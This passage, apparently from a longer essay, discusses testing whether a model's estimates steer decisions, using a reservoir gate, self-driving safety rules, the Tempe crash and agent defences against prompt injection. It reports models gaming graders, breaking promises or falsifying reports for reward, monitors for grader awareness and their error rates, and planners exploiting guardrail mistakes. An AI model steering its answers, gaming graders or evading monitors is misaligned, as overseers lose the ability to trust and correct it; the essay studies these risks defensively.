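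Evaluators can also compare answers that the gate rule will use with answers they will discard. They should ask for the chance of a flood *if the gate stays shut*, because an honest forecast of whether a flood will happen should depend on whether the rule uses it. Here is how three invented models might answer on days when the true chance is 0.05.

| What the evaluators do | Too few storms | Biased reports | Steering to keep the gate shut |
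|---|---|---|---|
| Use the normal rule, which opens the gate above 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Retrain with 50 more storms | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Retrain without the company's reports | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Discard the answer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Reverse the rule, so the gate opens below 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With the rule reversed, the steering model gives the true answer because the truth now keeps the gate shut.

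Real answers would vary more. Suppose the difference between a discarded answer and a used one has a standard deviation of 0.03 from day to day. Over 100 days, the average difference has a standard error of 0.003, so a gap of 0.04 would be easy to detect. But if the model steers on only one day in 100, the average gap is 0.0004, and evaluators would need about 22,500 days for that gap to equal two standard errors. They would do better to repeat the question many times on stormy days, when a false answer would matter most.

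The comparison also requires that the model can distinguish the answers evaluators will discard from the ones they will use. Otherwise, it will steer in both conditions, and the evaluators will see no difference. But a model that can distinguish them may also detect the test and answer honestly in both conditions.

### Whether answers follow their effects

Reversing the gate rule is an example of a more general test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In the paper's example, a mouse goes right because the cheese is usually on the right. If the cheese were usually on the left, and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it would go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe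 were wider.

The definition also requires the adaptation to stop when the actions no longer have an effect. This matters at the reservoir because a change to the gate rule could itself be evidence. An honest model might infer that the operators reversed the rule because they expected a drought. If its estimates change after the rule does, even when evaluators discard them, the model is probably responding to that information rather than trying to move the gate.

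A trained network with fixed weights usually isn't an agent by this definition. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a thermostat, which doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. A language model is harder to classify because its prompt can include information about what its answer will do.

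Evaluators should therefore apply the test to training as well. At the real reservoir, the contest between flood models favoured one that overestimated the danger, because its answers opened the gate. If the engineers disconnected the gate and repeated the contest, the accurate model would win. The selection process depends on the effects of the models' answers, even though each model is a fixed function.

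This definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of degree, based on how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a goal. Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who assumes it moves at random gives each move a probability of 0.5, for an average logarithm of −0.69. An observer who assumes it is after the cheese, but with limited skill, gives its moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, for an average of

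0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal it can't affect.

An honest estimator could score highly by this measure. If it gives high estimates before storms and low ones otherwise, and the gate rule uses them well, an observer could predict its answers almost perfectly by assuming that it wants to keep the town dry without wasting water. Reversing the gate rule would show that this assumption is wrong, because the honest estimator's answers would stay the same. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues may help separate true goals from spurious ones. They also warn that the score can be misleadingly low if evaluators measure the wrong variable, and that scoring a language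 model against its own text would reveal little. Their experiments used small grid worlds, and they expect the score to be difficult to calculate in larger settings.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

In their study of reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader wanted. In one test, a late version of o3 broke a promise far more often if it believed the grader would reward that. Another test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

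The researchers instilled these beliefs through training partly because a capable model may recognize a preference stated in its prompt as a test. In one example they selected, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote code in the style users wanted.

Their first attempts, which described only one authority's preference, failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style, then concluded that the leadership must want it too. The researchers therefore gave two authorities conflicting preferences in every set of documents. They checked this version on three models, each trained to please one of the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in most comparisons, although the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They also tried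 it on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research. On one measure of coding style, that model shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original model.

In a reservoir version of this test, researchers could teach one copy of the estimator that answers above 0.02 open the gate, and teach another copy that such answers keep it shut. Both copies would then estimate the chance of a flood with the gate shut, for the same days. Honest copies should agree. The documents used to teach them would have to leave out any information about the weather. If one set explained that the operators had changed the rule because floods had become rare, an honest copy should lower its estimate, and the two could disagree without either one steering.

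A difference between the copies would be good evidence of steering, but finding no difference would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results. With an unfamiliar model, they couldn't be sure whether a null result meant that the model wasn't seeking reward or that the method had failed. Their tasks were mostly short programming problems. Future models might also notice that someone had implanted a belief.

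### What behaviour leaves open

Even unlimited observation of a system in one setting may not reveal what it would do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments. The AI must then treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen, but they would lead it to choose different treatments for the new patients.

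| Average benefit | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| New patients, under one model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| New patients, under the other | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An observer who has watched the AI treat only the original patients can't know which treatment it will choose.

Their theorems give the conditions under which an observer can rule out some of the AI's choices in a changed environment. This is sometimes possible when the observer knows exactly what will change, especially if the new situation was already common in the data. Observing the AI in more environments also helps. But if the observer knows only that some part of the environment will change, but not how, they cannot rule out any choices from the AI's behaviour in the old environment. These results assume that the AI maximizes a known objective and correctly predicts the effects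 of its decisions in the original setting. The objective of an estimator that might be steering would be unknown, so the observer would have even less information.

A flood model could pass every test in a simulator and still steer at the real dam. The operators can reduce this risk by testing the model in many kinds of storm and with several gate rules, but they can't rule out steering from the model's answers alone.

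LawZero's invariance property has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a specification "rather than a practical black-box test". To show a violation, evaluators would need a swap like the one between East Town and West Town, but two real towns are unlikely to be similar enough. Bengio and colleagues think engineers could instead build the property into the training objective, which would move much of the checking from the model's answers to its training process.

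### Reading the model's internal state

Evidence from inside the network could help when the model's behaviour is ambiguous. If the model answers 0.01 while its internal calculations represent the chance as 0.05, it is probably not making an honest error. A model that had absorbed the irrigation company's bias would be more likely to represent 0.01 internally as well.

Researchers can find some signals of this kind. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, intervening against the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the signal partly drove the behaviour.

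These signals are still too unreliable to show whether a particular answer is honest. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reads a model's judgment of a candidate answer from its internal state. The readout had an AUC of 0.74 before the researchers asked for a judgment and 0.82 just before the model gave its verdict, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pushing the internal state in the direction of the readout also shifted the verdict.

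Suppose a monitor for steering had an AUC of 0.82 and its scores for steered and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width. If the operators accepted false alarms on 10% of honest answers, the monitor would catch about half of the steered ones. If 100 of 100,000 answers were steered, it would flag about 50 steered answers and 9,990 honest ones. Only about one flag in 200 would be correct, so the operators could use the monitor to choose which answers to investigate, but not to certify that the estimator is honest.

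## How far the separation holds as tasks become open-ended

The reservoir's operators could test their estimator for steering because they knew in advance what to ask it, what the gate could do and what they wanted to prevent. In an *open-ended task*, people can't list the possible actions, the relevant facts or the unacceptable outcomes beforehand, so a model has to supply some of what they would otherwise write into the rule.

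### Three ways to spend a company's money

Suppose a company wants a model to help spend its money. It first gives the model supplier invoices, then has it plan business trips, and finally has it run a research project to find a cheaper battery material.

| | Approve an invoice | Plan a trip | Run a research project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Pay, refuse or refer to a person | Millions of combinations of tickets and hotels | Any experiment, purchase, program or message |
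| Relevant facts | The order, the delivery and the supplier's account | Prices and times, but also strikes, visas and a traveller's bad knee | Partly unknown, since the project exists to find them |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Paying twice, too much or to the wrong account | Mostly easy to name, such as missing the meeting | Many that nobody has thought of |

For an invoice, the model only estimates the probability that the document matches a real order and delivery. People write everything else, including the rule that decides whether to pay. That rule might approve payment if the probability is above 0.98, the account is on the supplier list, and the amount is no more than the order. If the estimate is wrong, the company may pay for goods that never arrived, but it can't pay more than the order amount or send money to an account that isn't on the list.

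To plan a trip, the model has to propose the itineraries. The rule can reject any that cost too much or arrive too late, then choose the cheapest of the rest, but it can't choose a direct train that the model left out. The traveller could spot the omission in ten minutes on a booking site, so the company still has a fairly good check.

In the research project, the model proposes the experiments, predicts their results and drafts the specification, including what counts as success and which hazards to avoid. The company's rule might pick the plan with the highest expected value among those with a predicted chance of harm below 0.01. This rule is as easy to verify as the one for the reservoir gate, but it only selects among plans the model proposed, using values and chances of harm the model estimated.

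When a rule chooses among three plans written by a model, the choice adds less than 2 bits of information, while one long plan can contain thousands. The model has therefore determined nearly everything the company will do before the rule runs. An honest and capable model might do this well, but a proof about the rule would show only that the company follows the plan the model rated highest.

### Mobileye's rules for driving

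Driving is less open-ended, because a car can only steer, accelerate and brake, though nobody can list everything it will meet on the road. Engineers commonly divide the software into sensing (estimating what is around the car), planning (choosing a manoeuvre) and acting (operating the steering and brakes).

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed formal safety rules for the planning part of a self-driving car. They called the rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They thought testing cars on a list of scenarios gave weak evidence of safety, because a car can pass every scenario on the list and fail in a slightly different one.

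They also gave up on the goal of avoiding every accident. A car surrounded by traffic on a highway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it, and it can avoid such positions only by staying parked. RSS instead requires that the car never cause an accident and that it allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. This requirement, an interpretation of the legal duty of care, replaced a goal the engineers couldn't meet with one they could hope to prove things about.

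The rules begin as common sense. A driver should not hit the car ahead or cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as something others give, should take care where visibility is poor, and should avoid an accident if possible without causing another. The researchers then turn these into formulas. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

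or zero if this is negative. Here v is the following car's speed and u is the speed of the car ahead. The following car takes a time ρ to respond, might accelerate by up to a in that time, and then brakes by at least b. B is the hardest braking it expects from the car ahead.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour, with ρ = 0.5, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8. The safe distance is

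10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If the gap becomes shorter than this, the car must brake at a rate of at least b after the response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof works because two cars can't collide without first coming too close, and once they do, the required braking prevents the collision. The proof assumes that the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than B.

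RSS reduces each nearby car to a few numbers, so it doesn't need a list of traffic situations. The software calculates an acceleration limit for each car separately and applies the strictest one. A new arrangement of ten cars is therefore no harder to handle than a familiar one.

People still have to choose the numbers in the rule. If B, the hardest the car ahead is assumed to brake, is 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance rises to 45.4 metres. If the car ahead might stop instantly, it rises to 65.4 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that keeping such distances would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set these values, since each one is an assumption that drivers are allowed to make about one another.

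*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that the safety conditions in Mobileye's rules are optimal and converts them into a program for testing. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that nobody could derive the rules' logical consequences because Mobileye expressed them as equations of motion rather than in formal logic. It offers a version written in a logic of obligations and permissions.

Even a perfect formula needs correct inputs. Suppose the sensors measure the speed of the car ahead as 20 metres per second when it is really 15. The formula gives a safe distance of 40.4 metres, but the true safe distance is 51.3 metres, so a car that keeps the calculated distance is about 11 metres too close.

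Mobileye planned to test sensing separately. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a rate a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the company would have to start again after any change to the planning software. With a proof for the planner, only the sensing needs statistical testing, which engineers can do on recorded data.

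An estimated 100,000 or so hours of recordings would be enough if at least two independent systems can detect each object. If each of two systems makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 30,000, both would make one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But heavy rain might blind both systems at once, and the calculation would then be far too optimistic.

### The crash in Tempe

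On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had estimated in the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
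| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used an object's type and past positions to predict where it would go. But whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it. The sensors detected the woman throughout, but the software never combined those detections to determine that she was walking across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people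 crossing away from a crosswalk.

These estimates then went into a fixed rule for emergencies. To avoid violent braking at false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The emergency began 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay used up nearly all the remaining time. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

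The rule worked as written, but it was a bad rule even when the estimates were correct, because slower impacts do less harm. Earlier in the sequence, though, the estimates were the main problem. The car was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. Braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 29 metres, plus some distance while the braking built up. The changing classifications were evidence that the software did not know what was ahead. A rule that used this uncertainty, instead of one label at a time, could have slowed the car early, though it would also have slowed for many harmless objects.

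An independent backup system might also have prevented the death. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

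The human operator was supposed to be another check but was streaming a television show on a phone. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and to brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it is plausible given how early the sensors detected the pedestrian.

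### Learned and checked parts on the road today

Mobileye has used RSS as the basis for its self-driving car. In the design Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe, a learned function can also help with planning by scoring manoeuvres that a driving instructor might name, such as overtaking the car on the left. The planner considers at most about 10,000 possible paths. RSS limits what the car may do, while the learned scores help it drive comfortably and make progress. A poor score might make the ride slow or jerky, but it shouldn't cause a crash if the sensing is right.

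The best safety data come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 82% reduction is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,026.

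This is strong evidence that software can drive more safely than people on these roads. But Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped, which makes the task less open-ended (Quartz, 2026). Because the record covers the whole vehicle, we also can't tell from it how much of the improvement comes from learned parts and how much from fixed checks. The 270 million miles driven are less than a hundredth of the 30 billion that Mobileye's researchers thought necessary to demonstrate that a car meets their target for fatal accidents.

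### Fixing the plan before reading anything untrusted

Language-model agents have no equivalent of speed and distance for rules to check. An agent that handles a company's email may receive any text, including text from strangers who want to misdirect it. A gate that permits only a fixed list of typed actions can block any other action, but it can't verify that a permitted payment is going to the right place.

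*Plan-first* designs keep untrusted text away from the part that decides what to do. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a recent one.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a complete plan, including any branches and loops, before the system opens a single document.
2. Ordinary code traces how data would move through the plan. It rejects the plan if untrusted data would influence a sensitive action, or if private data would reach someone without permission to see it.
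3. A simple program carries out the plan exactly. Another model reads the untrusted documents and extracts values, such as the total on an invoice, but can't add or change steps.

If the code rejects the plan, the system stops. The planning model doesn't get a second attempt, because repeated attempts could help a bad plan get past the check.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking work. With the plan fixed in advance, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks without a check on the flow of data and 29.0% with one. The check ended about 53% of runs by rejecting the plan, usually because the plan used something from a document or web page in a sensitive action.

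Paying an invoice shows why this happens. The account number comes from an invoice sent from outside the company, and a payment is a sensitive action. The strict rule therefore forbids the payment, even though paying invoices is the whole task. The company could fix this by trusting the account number if it matches the one on its supplier list. Girrens and Wang suggest explicit checks of this kind as future work.

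The check added little security in this test because fixing the plan had already blocked most attacks. Attackers succeeded in four of 949 runs without the check and in none with it. The check might matter more against other attacks, and the authors say their tests cover some delayed attacks only weakly.

SPA also has a stricter mode that hides the descriptions of available tools from the planner, because a dishonest supplier might have written them. In this mode, success fell to 14.1% even without the check, mainly because the system often couldn't match the abilities required by the plan to real tools. The planner was a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, so success might fall less in either mode with a stronger one.

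### Why other designs lose less

Other recent systems report much smaller costs.

| System | What it restricts | Tasks completed without the restriction | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | Untrusted data in sensitive actions, and private data leaving | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| FlowSeal | Private data leaving | 81.2% | 72.4% |
| APPA | Much the same as SPA, but with ways to recover | 90.0–92.5% | 88.0–90.0% |
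| Twin Agent | The length of messages based on untrusted text | 61.2% | 62.5% |

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowSeal, a system built to stop personal assistants from revealing private records. Code outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the recipient is unknown, a separate language model compares the outgoing text with the protected records. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless requests. The best competing defence completed 75.9% but leaked far more under the researchers' new attacks.

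The learned checker accounts for most of this success. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed rule that blocked every unknown recipient, the system completed none of the requests. With a rule that allowed every unknown recipient, it completed 79.4% but leaked 24.9% of the private items in one kind of attack, compared with 0.5% for the full system. FlowSeal therefore limits both blocked requests and leaks by putting a learned estimate back into the check.

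The harmless requests were also fairly easy, since an assistant could usually satisfy them without revealing anything private. When the right outcome was to share a record and its owner would have agreed if asked, FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of the items, while the other defences in that comparison shared between 61.0% and 85.6%.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what happens after a rule blocks an action. The system reports what is missing and searches for a permitted way to continue. It might complete an earlier step, get approval for that one action, or have a trusted program remove the sensitive details. It can also start a temporary copy of the agent to read an untrusted document. The copy returns only a form with fixed fields, such as a number or a choice from a list, and the main agent never sees the document.

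On 20 kinds of office workflow, APPA completed 88% to 90% of tasks, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded. With one of the models, the completion rate fell to 35.0% without the recovery plans and to 56.5% without the temporary copies. This suggests that many of the tasks lost under a strict rule fail because the model has no other way to proceed after a refusal. But someone had to specify the approvals, the trusted programs and each tool's labels in advance, and the researchers designed the workflows themselves. A temporary copy that reads a misleading document can also return a false value in a valid field.

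Some work can't follow a fixed plan because the next step depends on results that don't exist when the work begins. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) point out in *Twin Agent* that a programmer fixing a bug has to run the code, see what fails and form a new theory. On the AgentDojo benchmark, their ordinary agent completed 61.9% of tasks, while CaMeL, an older system that plans first, completed 30.9%, though CaMeL had fewer retries than its designers allowed.

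Their alternative gives the untrusted bug report to an agent that can't change anything. A second agent can change the code but can't read the report, and receives only hints of up to 100 characters. On 232 software tasks, this pair succeeded 62.5% of the time, against 61.2% for an ordinary agent. When the two agents couldn't communicate, they solved none of the tasks, as expected, since the agent changing the code had no description of the bug.

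Even a hundred characters can carry over 600 bits, far more than a yes-or-no answer. Hu and colleagues rely on current models being hard to mislead in so few words and offer no formal guarantee. In their hardest test, the system took the harmful action in 4.7% of runs.

The four experiments used different models and mostly different tasks, so the sizes of the losses aren't directly comparable, but the systems' designs explain much of the pattern. SPA blocks a kind of dependence that is common in ordinary work. APPA avoids most of the loss because people have listed acceptable ways around a refusal. FlowSeal and Twin Agent rely less on such a list because they let a model judge what is safe to pass on, so their protection is only as good as that judgement. Open-ended tasks make the list harder to write, which pushes designers towards using a model's judgement instead.

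### LawZero's planned agent

LawZero hopes to make a learned judge trustworthy enough for this role, and eventually to build its agent on the same honest predictor. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said such an agent might run research by estimating how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and preferring informative experiments that are unlikely to hurt anyone.

Suppose two theories of a battery's failure are equally likely. One experiment gives a positive result 90% of the time under the first theory and 10% under the second, so it would provide 0.53 bits of information on average. Another, with chances of 60% and 40%, would provide only 0.03 bits. A short program can calculate these figures and choose the first experiment, and anyone can check it. But the model supplied the theories, the experiments and the percentages, so an honest model matters much more than a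 verified program.

Bengio thinks a mathematical definition of harm is essentially impossible where people and society are involved, so he would ask the predictor about harm in ordinary language. If the word could mean several things, an honest predictor should give a less certain answer, and the guardrail would probably reject the action. Suppose an experiment would drain a pond, and the predictor gives a 0.3 probability that this counts as harm. If the limit is 0.01, the guardrail blocks the experiment. This is a sensible default, but new research has many side effects of unclear importance, so the guardrail might block a great deal of useful work.

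The greater danger is still a strong planner that finds the guardrail's mistakes, especially if it can learn from past rejections. Bengio considers the fully adversarial case hopeless because no guardrail will be perfect. He proposes training the planner and the guardrail together, as one network that answers different kinds of questions. The training would avoid optimizing the planner where the guardrail is uncertain.

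This removes the incentive to defeat the guardrail, which improves on training the agent and the guardrail separately. It works less well when the network is confidently wrong, since nothing would mark those mistakes as uncertain. The design also makes the guardrail less independent. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that a Scientist AI guardrail would be valuable around another company's agent because it was built differently, and Bengio agreed. When one network both proposes an action and judges it, the same false belief can make the action look both useful and harmless.

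The safety paper by Bengio and colleagues proves its bound only for the predictor, and even that bound depends on quantities nobody can calculate. Bengio said that similar mathematics applies to the agent, leaving an exponentially small chance that it achieves a difficult and harmful goal of its own accord, but the paper does not prove this.

Wiblin also raised doubts about timing and cost, arguing that a separate guardrail as capable as the agent it watches would roughly double the computing bill. Bengio replied that a guardrail can be smaller because it specializes in predicting harm, but he accepted that the agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models. LawZero can't pay for that. It had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. It plans to train small models from scratch and retrain existing ones, hoping that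 good results will persuade companies or governments to fund the full version.

Bengio expected the engineering to take another year or two, and companies may have built far more powerful agents by then. Wiblin said many safety researchers prefer to patch current systems because patches that cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10% would achieve four times as much as a perfect design that removed the last 10%. Bengio answered that even a 1% chance is unacceptable and that people should pursue both, at a small fraction of what companies now spend. The comparison also holds only if the patches work, which he doubts. His case for trying the design is strong, but it doesn't show that the design will be ready in time.

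Wiblin also wondered whether a model trained to explain data would be any good at practical work such as using a website. Bengio would train it on records of what other agents did and what followed. The model would then need retraining to learn from its own actions, at least until researchers find a good way for models to learn continually. This limit would affect a long research project sooner than a one-off task.

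### Where the separation is likely to hold

The best sign that a model's estimates can be kept separate from the rules that decide is that a few measurable quantities capture what matters, even in situations nobody has foreseen. For a car following another, these are distance and speed, and for an invoice they are the order, amount and account. People can then write a rule about those quantities without imagining every case. But no short set of measurements describes what matters about an arbitrary research plan.

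The separation is also easier to maintain if the system can commit to the steps before it reads anything untrustworthy or sees any results. It can nearly always do this when handling an invoice. When arranging a trip, it can do so until a flight is cancelled, and when debugging it hardly can at all. If later steps have to depend on new information, the separation can still hold as long as that information fits into a few fixed fields that somebody can check against another source.

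A refusal must also be safe and cause little disruption. A company can hold an invoice for a day, and a car can usually slow down, though stopping on a highway can be dangerous. If refusals are too disruptive, people will loosen the rule or let a model grant exceptions, as FlowSeal's results suggest they might have to.

Finally, someone needs a way to find the model's mistakes without relying on the model. A supplier can complain about a missing payment, and a second set of sensors can detect a pedestrian the model missed. But a false theory in a research project may go unnoticed for years, especially if the same model chose the experiments meant to test it.

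Most open-ended work contains some steps with these features. A company can cap the battery project's spending, require approval for dangerous chemicals, and allow its computers to contact only listed addresses. Such rules can prevent some serious harms even if no one understands the research plan. But the model still chooses what to investigate and makes most of the judgements about whether it is safe.
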